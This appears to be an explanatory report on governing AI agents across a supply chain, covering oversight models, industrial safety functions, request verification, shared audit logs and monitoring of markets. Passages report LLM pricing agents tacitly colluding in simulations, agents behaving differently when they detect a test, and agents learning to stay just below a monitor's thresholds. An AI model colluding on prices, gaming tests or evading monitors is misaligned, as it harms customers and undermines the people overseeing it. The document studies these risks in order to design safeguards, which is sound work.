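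Supply chains are only partly comparable to power grids, which have to match supply and demand continuously and can spread a fault in seconds. Supply chains can hold stock. Company A, for example, keeps two days of brake housings in its warehouse. A supply chain therefore has less need of a central operator, and a human coordinator would usually have more time to act.

### What a central coordinator could do

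A coordinator can notice things that no single company can, such as five buyers' agents all turning to the same foundry after B's furnace fails. If there is too little capacity for all five, E could send the castings to the plants closest to stopping instead of to the fastest or highest bidders. Shared information can also reduce costs in normal times, as it did in a simulation by Long and colleagues in which an orchestrator passed on customer demand to the companies.

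E would still depend on honest reports. If it gave priority to the emptiest warehouse, every buyer would have reason to understate its stock. E could request evidence, such as delivery records from D. It could also charge for priority, but that would again favour companies with more money.

There is a good case for compulsory powers where a failure would endanger people outside the companies, as a power cut does, because a voluntary agreement gives weak protection to a hospital that never signed it. For brake housings, where the usual harm is scrap and idle lines, the companies could let E collect data, warn them, propose schedules and send the command to pause new commitments, while each company kept control of its own equipment. If E failed, the plants could continue on the last agreed schedule for a while.

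### Common rules with local control

Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to international aviation, which works without a world control centre. Controllers in one country hand an aircraft over to those in the next. Both follow standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the pilot always knows which controller to answer to.

The brake-housing companies could adopt a similar arrangement. They would agree on what "delivery date" means, what an agent must do when it receives a pause command, and who at each company can act on a warning at night. They would also agree on when one company takes over from another. For example, B might be in charge of a casting until D has loaded it, and D would then be in charge until C has signed for it.

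A common rule needs someone to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it. Spain, for example, had rules on voltage control that some power stations did not follow. Even with common rules and local control, nobody may be able to prevent a harm that arises from several companies' combined decisions.

### Peer oversight and the polluting factories

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formally defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A decision process has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome.

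The first example has three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose in order. If factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks B, factory 3 can save the fish by picking C, so it is responsible if it picks A. But if factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, fish die whatever factory 3 does. Factory 2 isn't responsible under the definition either, because even if it had picked B, factory 3 could still have picked A. Fish die in six of the eight possible sequences, and in four of those six nobody is responsible.

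Changing who controls the factories can ensure that someone is responsible whenever fish die. If one company runs factories 2 and 3, it is responsible because it can always use the two lakes that factory 1 left free. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company doesn't work, because factory 3 can still cause fish to die whichever lakes that company chooses.

In a larger example, factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as factories 1, 2 and 3, and fish die only when four factories use one lake. One AI agent in charge of all six could always prevent harm, but nobody could make up for its mistakes. If one agent runs factories 1 to 3 and another runs 4 to 6, either agent can put one load in each lake. The other can then add at most two loads to any lake, because only two of its factories reach it, so no lake gets more than three. Either agent can therefore save all the fish on its own. If fish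 die, both are responsible, so the process has two-oversight.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. For the three factories, no division gives two-oversight. The idea resembles separation of duty in information security, where different people must carry out the critical steps of a process.

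The proof assumes that agents act one at a time, that each knows the exact state of the process when it chooses, and that everyone agrees beforehand which outcomes are harmful. It also assumes that a designer can reassign decisions freely, but B will not give C control of its furnaces. In the proof, being responsible means only that an agent could have prevented harm, and two agents that run on the same model could both fail to do so.

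A's agent could have prevented the waste by not placing the mistaken order for 400 housings, and B's by refusing it, so both were responsible under the definition. The waste still happened because neither detected the error in the sales figure. Another agent with the power to block orders would help only if it had data other than the sales figure.

A veto also makes two-oversight look easier than it is. If two agents can each block any order, each can prevent every wasted casting by refusing all orders. But if A also counts an idle assembly line as harm, refusing all orders is no longer safe, and there may be no way to divide control so that each agent can prevent both harms.

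## Safety checks at the machine and the plant

A wrong order can still reach a machine with people standing next to it, no matter how companies divide control over orders. Factories protect those people with safety functions, which are separate from normal control and bring equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. B's furnace has one that cuts the heating when the metal gets too hot, whatever schedule the agents have agreed on.

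### Why protection is separate from normal control

B's normal controller reads a thermometer and adjusts the heating to hold the metal at a target temperature. If the same controller also provided the protection, a thermometer stuck at a low reading could cause the furnace to overheat and prevent the controller from detecting it. B therefore gives the safety function its own sensor, logic and switch. Separate protection is also easier to test, because it has one simple job and B rarely changes it, while the scheduling software may change every week.

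CISA and its partner agencies list bypassed safety processes among the risks AI brings to industrial equipment. Their guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because a model can produce plausible but false data. The guidance is less strict about simpler kinds of AI, such as small predictive models that run inside a machine's controller and help keep the equipment in a known safe state.

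In *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*, Bartels, Komesker and colleagues propose a dependability score for factories that agents control. The score is a weighted average of how closely production follows the plan and how well it stays within its safety margins. If safety had a weight of 0.2, a plant that kept perfectly to its schedule but had no safety margin left would still score 0.8. Engineers can use such a score to compare control designs, but a safety function has to act when one limit is crossed, however well everything else is going.

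### One request from an outside agent

Suppose B lets E's agent request changes to the furnace. The agent asks for a target of 1,450 °C instead of 1,420 °C, so that the metal fills the moulds better. With assumed limits, the request passes through these stages:

1. **Permission.** B's gateway checks that the message comes from E and that E may request temperature changes.
2. **Plausibility.** Software checks whether the change makes sense at this moment, for example that the furnace is running and nobody is repairing it.
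3. **Operating limits.** The controller accepts targets from 1,380 to 1,480 °C, so 1,450 passes. A mistyped 1,540 would go no further.
4. **Safety function.** If the heating control sticks and the metal keeps getting hotter, a separate sensor detects 1,550 °C and the safety logic calls for a stop.
5. **Physical stop.** A switch disconnects the heating but leaves the cooling water running, so the furnace stops getting hotter.

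The first three stages check the request. Because the last two respond to the furnace itself, they still work if a forged message passes those checks. They also have to be automatic, because the furnace can overheat faster than a person can respond. B must make sure nobody outside B can change the 1,550 °C limit, or a bad message could disable this protection too.

### How often the protection fails

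Safety functions sometimes fail when the plant needs them. Engineers call each occasion on which a function has to act a demand, and estimate

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose B's function fails on one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. Before the agents were introduced, the furnace reached its safety limit once in ten years, which gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 hazardous events a year, or one in 2,000 years. The agents run the furnace hotter and leave shorter pauses, which raises demands to 0.8 a year and hazardous events to 0.004 a year, or one in 250 years.

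The risk is eight times higher, but the safety hardware is unchanged, so an inspector who tested only the sensor, logic and switch would find nothing wrong. B can notice the change by counting how often the safety function activates.

To return to the old risk with better hardware, B would need a failure probability of 0.000625. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels. B would have to move from level 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, to level 3, which covers 0.0001 to 0.001. Lowering the agents' maximum temperature would probably be cheaper.

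The formula is meant for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. With more frequent demands it gives results that are too high. Suppose the function breaks unnoticed once in 100 years on average, and B tests it once a year. Each break then lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, which is where the 0.005 comes from. If demands are frequent, one will almost always arrive before the next test, so nearly every break leads to an accident. But there can't be more accidents than breaks if B repairs the function after each accident. For demands that arrive at random, the more exact result is

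events per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

where λ is the number of breaks per year (0.01), D the number of demands per year and T the time between tests (one year).

| Demands per year | Events per year, simple formula | Events per year, more exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

For functions that act often, such as a light barrier that stops a robot whenever a worker reaches in, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

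Both formulas can also give results that are too low. They assume that the demand and the failure have separate causes, but a power surge could damage both the heating control and the safety switch. They also assume a constant failure probability, but if agents cause frequent stops, workers may be tempted to bypass the safety function to keep production going.

### Verification of requests

The permission and plausibility checks keep many bad requests from reaching the equipment. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, covers such checks in its recommendation NE 178, dated 10 March 2025, and calls the concept "verification of request". An earlier recommendation, NE 175, opened plant data to outside software, and NE 178 adds a controlled way for that software to request changes.

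Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built all six steps of the concept on a single industrial computer:

1. Authentication and authorisation establish who sent the request and what the sender may change.
2. Request verification checks that the request is complete and valid.
3. Mapping translates a general request, such as a new motor speed, into the plant's internal settings.
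4. Propagation holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority.
5. Acceptance checks whether the equipment is ready and any required staff are present.
6. Mapping verification calculates the new value of each setting and compares it with the allowed range.

If any value fails a check, the plant rejects the whole request. This prevents partial changes, such as adding more of one ingredient without the matching amount of another. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the sender learns the status of its request without seeing the plant's internal details.

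Zhao and colleagues tested the system with eight cases in a laboratory. The one valid request set a stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute. The others included an unknown user, an operator without permission, a missing description, absent staff and a value outside the allowed range. The system handled all eight as intended. But staff triggered the requests by hand, and each invalid case broke one explicit rule, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a harmful request that looks normal. Zhao and colleagues write that industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice.

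The design has three weaknesses for use between companies. The system checks permission before a request enters the queue, so if B withdrew E's authority while a request was waiting, the plant might still carry it out. In the test, one request was rejected with a message that key personnel were not present. If B sent that message to an outside agent, the agent would learn when the plant was short of staff. Optimisation software installed on the gateway skips the permission check because the designers treat it as trusted.

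*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype in which outside software can ask a plant to close the valve that fills a water tank. The plant rejects the request if the water level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum, because the tank could run low once the supply stops. The prototype reports success after changing the valve's setting in software, on the assumption that the valve has moved. At the furnace, B would want a temperature reading as confirmation.

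Pakala and Diedrich also note that under NE 178, plants should try to automate the acceptance step and avoid human involvement. The software may therefore check that B's shift leader is on site without telling the shift leader about the change. B could require the shift leader's consent for selected requests, but those requests would then have to wait.

Many older controllers can't perform even the first step, because they carry out any command that reaches them. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) moves the checks to the network boundary in front of such a controller. One rule sets who may connect, and another sets which commands a connected supplier may send. In its example, the boundary blocks four types of write command in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. If B allowed E to send one of these types, a filter based only on command type would let through a target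 of 1,950 °C as well as one of 1,450 °C, so B would still need a range check.

An order can also start a machine without any request to change a setting. In the Stuttgart bidding system, the provider's agent finds the machine function that an accepted order needs and runs it on the machine's controller. Dietrich and colleagues built capability and capacity checks into the bidding, but these don't detect whether a worker is inside the machine, so the machine's own safety functions have to do that.

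### Permissions that depend on past behaviour

NE 178 treats each request separately. *Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* (Beregi et al., 2021) proposes adjusting an agent's permissions according to its record. The paper's Manufacturing Agent Accountability Framework covers the machines of one factory and leaves planning centralised. Each machine's agent has an accountability score between 0 and 1, which the agent can't see. After every order, software recalculates the score from production logs and the customer's feedback.

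The score limits how far the agent may depart from the prescribed production steps. Suppose a drilling step normally takes ten minutes and the factory can spare ten more. An agent with a score of 1 could use all ten extra minutes, while one with a score of 0.3 could use three. The score limits extra money, energy and material in the same way.

With only resource limits, an agent could save time by not waiting for paint to dry. The framework therefore adds rules about the order of tasks. An agent may start a task only if its machine has the right capability, the product needs the task, and all earlier steps are complete. Other rules prevent a product from going through two alternative tasks, so once a machine has started to polish a tool, the tool can't also be sent for varnishing.

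Beregi and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated hand-tool factory with 30 machines, each with its own agent. They ran about 10,000 simulations of a year's production and varied the maximum score from 0 to 1. With well-behaved agents, customer satisfaction was highest at a maximum score of 0.31 and fell sharply once agents had too much freedom. When five agents tried to do tasks out of order or use too many resources, the best maximum was 0.22. The framework reduced those five agents' scores to zero, which effectively excluded them from production.

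The factory could exclude them because other agents could do all of their tasks. If B has only one suitable furnace, excluding that furnace's agent means running the furnace by hand or stopping it. Some freedom also helped the factory's agents please customers. A fifth of the customers' wishes were missing from their orders, so agents could add extras, such as an electronic tag on a hammer. A carmaker doesn't want unrequested extras on a brake housing, so the best maximum for C would probably be lower.

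The study measured customer satisfaction and left safety for later work. Customer feedback won't show that a machine nearly crushed somebody's hand, so an agent can score high on satisfaction and still be unsafe near people.

### A carrier's vehicle in C's plant

Fixed limits work less well when machines from different makers meet. Suppose D's driverless vehicle brings castings into C's plant. Whether it can drive safely depends on its brakes and C's floor, and neither company knows both in advance.

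Conditional safety certificates, developed by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, address this problem. Engineers work out beforehand which safety guarantees a machine can give and under what conditions. Some conditions concern the machine itself, such as working brakes, and others are requirements that its surroundings must meet. While the machines operate, software checks which conditions hold and selects a mode whose guarantee is still valid. People have already assessed each combination, so the software doesn't have to create a safety argument during operation.

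In C's main aisle, a worker can step out from behind a rack two metres ahead of the vehicle, so C demands that every vehicle can stop within two metres. The vehicle needs 0.4 seconds to react. It can brake at 1.5 m/s² on a dry floor and 0.5 m/s² on a wet one. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate.

| Speed | Floor | Stopping distance |
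|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Dry | 1.35 m |
| 1.5 m/s | Wet | 2.85 m |
| 0.3 m/s | Wet | 0.21 m |

The vehicle's certificate therefore allows 1.5 m/s only if C guarantees a dry floor. When coolant leaks into the aisle, C's system withdraws that guarantee and the vehicle slows to 0.3 m/s. If the vehicle's brakes also report a fault, no guarantee remains and the vehicle has to stop.

The connection between the vehicle and the plant can also fail. C could renew the guarantee every half second, and the vehicle would treat a missing renewal as a withdrawal. In the worst case, the vehicle travels 0.75 metres before it detects the withdrawal, 0.6 metres while it reacts and 0.72 metres while it slows down. C therefore has to withdraw the guarantee while the vehicle is at least 2.1 metres from the puddle. If C's sensor fails to detect the leak, the vehicle keeps driving at full speed with a certificate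 that appears valid.

The safer mode is also slower, taking 11 minutes for a 200-metre trip that takes about two minutes at full speed. C's managers may therefore be tempted to define "dry" loosely, even if D's engineers meant something stricter.

A digital dependability identity is a machine-readable record of a machine's safety information. It can include a conditional certificate, along with known hazards, failure rates, test evidence and the maker's assumptions. Before the first delivery, C's engineers could use it to check whether the vehicle's maker had assumed wider aisles than C has. The certificate then covers conditions that change during the visit.

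Both methods cover only conditions that engineers have described in advance. Bartels and colleagues conclude from earlier research that most safety methods for complex networks of machines are not dynamic enough. One system they review adds a safety agent with preset hazard rules, but it focuses on control devices and doesn't provide fault tolerance at higher levels of the factory.

### Official guidance and standards

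The CISA guidance is addressed to operators of critical infrastructure, but much of its advice would suit B and C. It recommends that operators:

- test AI for effects on safety, such as delays, and use a test system before production where possible
- make sure that every AI-enabled process can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation
- train workers to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear
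- require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

Competition may make this advice harder to follow. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee writes that AI is moving from supporting roles into direct control of equipment, and that pressure from boards and investors is leaving less time for testing. He also advises companies to remain able to run without AI in case a vendor disappears. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems and would benefit if companies took these warnings seriously.

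Older safety standards still apply when an agent sends the orders. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks like D's vehicle. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. This distinction matters if an agent can switch a robot to another product, because an arm that is safe while moving a smooth plastic cover may be dangerous while moving a casting with sharp edges. C's engineers therefore have to assess the new task before the agent can choose it.

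Safety messages can also travel over ordinary industrial networks. Part 15 of the IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) specifies how, but using it in an ordinary device does not make it a safety device. The integrity level of the whole system depends on how its builders implement the standard. C therefore can't judge whether D's vehicle is safe by its communication protocol alone.

### Safe machines that make the wrong part

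When A's agent sends C a tool setting that makes a housing's bore too wide, C's machine can cut the housing without endangering anyone nearby. The guard is closed and the spindle runs within its limits, so the safety function does not stop the machine. But if the faulty housing is installed in a car, the brake may fail and people far from C's plant may be injured.

A request check could catch the error if C compared the setting with the approved drawing for that part. Range checks are weaker, especially if they examine each setting separately. B might allow a higher pouring temperature and a shorter cooling time that are each safe alone but together leave cavities in the castings. B would need trial castings or a good model of the process to set limits on combinations of settings.

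The order for 400 unneeded housings would pass every check in this section, because no safety function tests whether anyone needs the castings. A has permission to order, the furnace is ready, and the temperature is normal.

C can find some faulty parts by inspecting them. Cutting open one housing from each batch may reveal cavities, but it won't reveal a wrong dimension in the drawing. To find that error, C would need a copy of the design that A's engineers approved, and the copy could not come through the agent that sent the wrong setting.

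## Shared records, monitoring and joint tests

Six months after A sells a car, a brake housing cracks, and A's workshop finds a cavity in the casting. A wants to know whether B poured the metal too hot and, if so, who chose the temperature. All five companies have logs, but the logs don't fit together:

| Company | What its log identifies | Clock | How long it keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each car and its housings | Accurate | 10 years |
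| B | Each melt, which fills 20 moulds | Furnace controller, still on winter time | 2 years |
| C | Each housing, by serial number | Accurate to a minute | 5 years |
| D | Each truckload | Satellite time | 1 year |
| E | Each production slot | Universal time | Requests 2 years, the data behind them 30 days |

C stamped a serial number on the housing, but it had castings from three melts in stock that day and didn't record which one it used. B poured one of the three at 1,450 °C instead of the usual 1,420 °C. B's log puts that pour at 02:14. E's log, converted to local time, shows its agent requesting the higher temperature at 02:40, apparently too late to matter. But B's clock was an hour slow, so the pour really took place at 03:14, after the request. Investigators can be sure which event came first only if

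|t₁ − t₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the recorded times and ε₁ and ε₂ the largest possible errors of the two clocks. Here the gap is 26 minutes and the error 60. Even with the order settled, nobody can find out why E's agent made the request, because E deleted the underlying data five months ago. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

The investigators of the Iberian blackout had similar trouble. According to the news agency Lusa (2025), they needed five months and about 150 formal requests to collect their data. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* puts the total at more than 300 gigabytes of data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the expert panel as saying it still could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings.

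### Joining the logs

Reid and colleagues propose an audit system in which each company keeps its own part of the record. Building one for the brake housings would take four steps.

**Identity.** Every agent gets an identifier that any partner can trace to a responsible company. Without one, investigators may trace an action to an agent that they can't link to any company in the network. The identifier doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do, so B also needs a record that E's agent was allowed to request temperature changes, within what limits and for how long. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, add that investigators have to check whether that permission was valid at the time of the request, rather than on the day of the investigation.

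Each company digitally signs the records of its own agents' actions. The signing software computes a hash of the record and combines it with the company's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

Each record refers to the record that led to it. B's temperature change refers to E's request, and the melt refers to the temperature change. These links show the order of events without relying on the clocks, because B can't accept a request before E has sent it. Somebody still has to link the records to the metal. If B casts the melt number into each housing, the housing can be traced to its melt even though C mixed its stock.

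**A log that reveals alteration.** Each new entry includes the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If B changes record 12, the hash of that record and every later hash change too. B could recompute them all, so it sends its latest hash to the other companies every hour. It can then secretly rewrite only the records it has logged since it last sent a hash. The partners have to compare the hashes they receive, or B could show A and C different histories. If B finds a mistake, it adds a correction and leaves the original in place.

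### What a signature doesn't prove

If C signs a measurement of 42.00 mm, the signature shows only that C reported that figure. The gauge may have been worn, C may have made the figure up, or C may have left out a second measurement that failed. Li and Xia warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system makes false records look trustworthy by signing them correctly.

They propose a trust-evidence envelope, a shared file for one delegated action. It opens with a fixed description of the action, the companies and how the evidence will be used. Each company then adds signed statements and can't overwrite anyone else's. In one of their scenarios, a customer's log shows that its system blocked an action, while the provider's log shows that the action took effect. The envelope preserves both accounts and the objections to them, but a person or institution that both sides accept has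 to decide which account is right.

Independent evidence helps more than another signature from the same source. A can measure the cracked housing, and B's electricity supplier's meter shows when the furnace drew more power. Even this fails if all the sources collude, as Li and Xia acknowledge. They have not built or tested the envelope, so its cost and its value in a real dispute are unknown. A complete log also doesn't settle who was at fault. Wang and colleagues point out that responsibility for the same delay can depend on which version of the agreement was in force.

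### Patterns across companies

Some harmful patterns, like the rush of five buyers to one foundry after B's furnace failure, leave nothing suspicious in any one company's log. Reid and colleagues describe a similar rush that repeats from seller to seller. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many buyers' agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, partly because of automated trading.

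Parallel price rises are harder to recognise, because they can look like a response to higher costs. For example, three foundries' agents might sell similar castings and see each other's prices. Each could learn that cutting its price gains nothing, because the others match the cut, and that the others often follow a rise. All three may then settle on a high price without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

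The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article with the same title that the team looked for sudden changes in four signs of automated pricing, including the number of price changes a day and the speed of reaction to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two signs changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them from the summer of 2017.

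Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but that a station with no local competitor gained nothing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was almost 40% according to Clark and Ershov, and about 36% according to Reid and colleagues. Stations in those markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

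This pattern fits tacit collusion but doesn't prove it. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Petrol is also a standard product with public prices, whereas B's rivals negotiate casting prices privately, which makes it harder for them to match each other's prices.

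### Newer evidence on language models

The German software predates language-model agents, so the evidence on those comes from simulations. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four small, cheap models set prices in markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each combination. The sellers couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. Lee measured collusion as

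Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Δ was 79%. It was 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with a DeepSeek model. Sellers running on GPT-5 nano earned no extra profit, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. The high prices lasted despite a strong temptation. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34.

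Using agents from different vendors does not reliably prevent collusion. Overall, markets with a mix of models were about as collusive as markets where all sellers used the same model, although the market with one seller per model was less collusive. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the models they contained. Gemini opened with the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude undercut it slightly and earned more. An investigator who looked only for the company that raised prices first would miss the companies that profited most.

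Inspecting the model and its instructions isn't enough to predict how pricing agents will behave, according to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). Agents that set a new price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead received a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally.

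Two experiments tested remedies for collusion between software sellers. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a written warning lowered prices in a two-seller market but left some above the competitive level. Expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and a new competitor lowered them further. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied pairs of sellers that could divide up a market. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without any rules, and a written ban did not reliably reduce it. An outside monitor that logged every case and could impose penalties cut the figure to 5.6%. In both experiments the software had data on the whole market. A monitor for real foundries would have incomplete data and could fine companies only if they or the law gave it that power.

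### From an alert to a pause

Several proposals for such monitors use graded responses. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), automated overseers flag unusual activity, and a second automated level can temporarily hold transactions while it gathers data. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits for the agents involved and, in extreme cases, pausing all non-essential activity. The system resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

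For the brake-housing chain and its neighbours, a monitor could check every hour whether an unusual number of buyers are approaching the same supplier. That is 8,760 checks a year. Assume that four dangerous surges occur and the monitor catches all of them, but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. It then produces about 88 false alarms, and only one alarm in 23 is real. If every alarm stopped new orders for two hours, trading would be paused for 184 hours a year. Grading the response makes the false alarms much cheaper. If nine in ten of them end at each stage, the result is:

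| Stage | Response | False alarms that reach it each year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person examines the pattern for ten minutes | 88 | Ten minutes' work |
| Slower transactions | Unusually large orders wait 30 minutes | 9 | Late answers, reserved capacity |
| Pause | No new commitments for two hours | 1 | Missed slots, half-empty trucks |

The drawback is a slower reaction to real surges. Agents that answer within ten seconds can complete dozens of bidding rounds in the first ten minutes. The monitor should therefore slow transactions automatically if the pattern persists, while a person decides whether to pause them. A false pause would do the most harm during a genuine shortage, when a buyer may have only hours to find a replacement. The companies could exempt urgent orders, but then every agent would have an incentive to label its orders urgent.

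Slowing a market can also have side effects. German petrol stations used to change prices up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Since 1 April 2026 they may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that margins on petrol then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no clear change for diesel. This may be because the rule made rivals more predictable. The evidence is weak because the study covered only four weeks during an energy crisis and had no comparison group, since the rule applied to every station at once. A half-hour delay on large orders is a different measure, but it would also need to be checked for side effects.

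The choice of operator matters as much as the thresholds. E already has most of the data, but if it charges for each booking, every pause costs it money. A could use what it learned about suppliers' spare capacity when negotiating prices. An independent body funded by all the companies would have fewer conflicts of interest, provided small suppliers have a say in running it. Its duty officer could order a pause of limited length, and each company could still pause its own agents at any time.

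Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact trigger thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But a supplier can't easily contest a pause under a rule it has never seen. The operator could publish the stages and the grounds for appeal, and let an outside auditor check the secret thresholds.

### Testing with the partners' real agents

Monitoring detects problems in live trading, but joint tests can find some of them earlier. Testing the agents together matters because, as Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025, agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe as a group. In a joint test, the companies connect their actual agents in a copy of the system that can't order metal or start machines. They could replay the mistaken order for 400 housings, withdraw an agent's authority halfway through a negotiation, or stop B's simulated furnace while several buyers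 need castings.

A could instead build its own imitation of B's agent, and may have to for unknown future partners. But A's engineers would build their own assumptions into the imitation. If they think "delivery date" means arrival, they will build the imitation to use that meaning too, and the test will never reveal the misunderstanding. Testing against copies of A's own agent has a similar flaw. Lee's uniform markets were a poor guide to how the mixed ones would behave, and two sellers running on GPT-5 nano were enough to keep any market from settling.

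A joint test can miss problems even when it uses the companies' real agents. An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. The results also go out of date when a company changes its model or instructions. If each of the five companies has an old and a new version in service, there are 32 possible combinations. The companies could test the most common combinations and repeat the test after major changes.

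B also takes a risk by joining the test, because A could run a thousand negotiations against B's agent to find the lowest price it accepts. B can protect itself by giving the test version invented costs and limiting the number of runs, or by asking for a neutral host that doesn't pass on individual offers. Reid and colleagues report that developers are working on shared test environments, but they list environments for agents from several independent organisations as an open problem.

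### Secrets, competition law and small suppliers

B sends only a hash of each furnace record to the shared log at the time and keeps the record itself private. If a housing fails, B shows the full record to an investigator. B has to add a random number before hashing. Otherwise A could hash every whole temperature from 1,380 to 1,480 °C, only 101 values, and see which one matches. Even with the random number, the number of log entries may reveal how much B produces. Li and Xia suggest a company should list what it has left out of a disclosure, so the recipient can judge whether the rest is enough.

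Competition law limits sharing too. Clark and Ershov describe the danger of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common service that has data from all of them. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, alleging that landlords had coordinated through it. If E showed B's current prices to rival foundries for transparency, it could create the parallel pricing that the monitor is supposed to detect. The monitor needs only request counts to find buying surges. Price data should go to a body that doesn't sell to or advise any of the foundries.

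Small suppliers would bear a large share of the cost. If B has ten customers who each want a different log format, and each format takes five days' work, B spends 50 days. A common format would cut that to five. B might also let E manage its signing key. This would save money, but E could then sign records in B's name, so the signatures would be weak evidence in a dispute between them.

This research reports no manufacturer using a complete scheme. Reid and colleagues argue for theirs without measuring it, and Wang and colleagues tested theirs in simulation. They also cite the data space Catena-X, but for its work on control over data, not as proof that joint records of agents' actions work. The nearest working example is the German register of fuel prices, which has collected price changes almost in real time since 2013 and covers about 15,000 stations. DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol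 stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reported that a consumer service used the register's data to find that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the noon rule. Pricing software can use the same public data to track every competitor. Fuel prices are also easier to collect than the records in a log for brake housings would be, because the law requires every station to report them and they are already displayed on roadside signs.

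## Who answers for harm under contract and law

Even if the five companies' logs fit together and everybody agrees on how the cracked brake housing came about, the companies can still disagree about who answers for it. Causing harm, being answerable for it and having to pay for it are separate things. With the 400 unneeded housings, the employee at A who mistyped the sales figure and the agents of A and B all helped cause the waste. A's purchasing manager is answerable, since colleagues can reasonably ask why nobody checked an unusual order. A has to pay because it bought the castings. An insurer may have to pay for harm that it neither caused nor could have prevented.

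### Many hands and the nearest operator

When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials.

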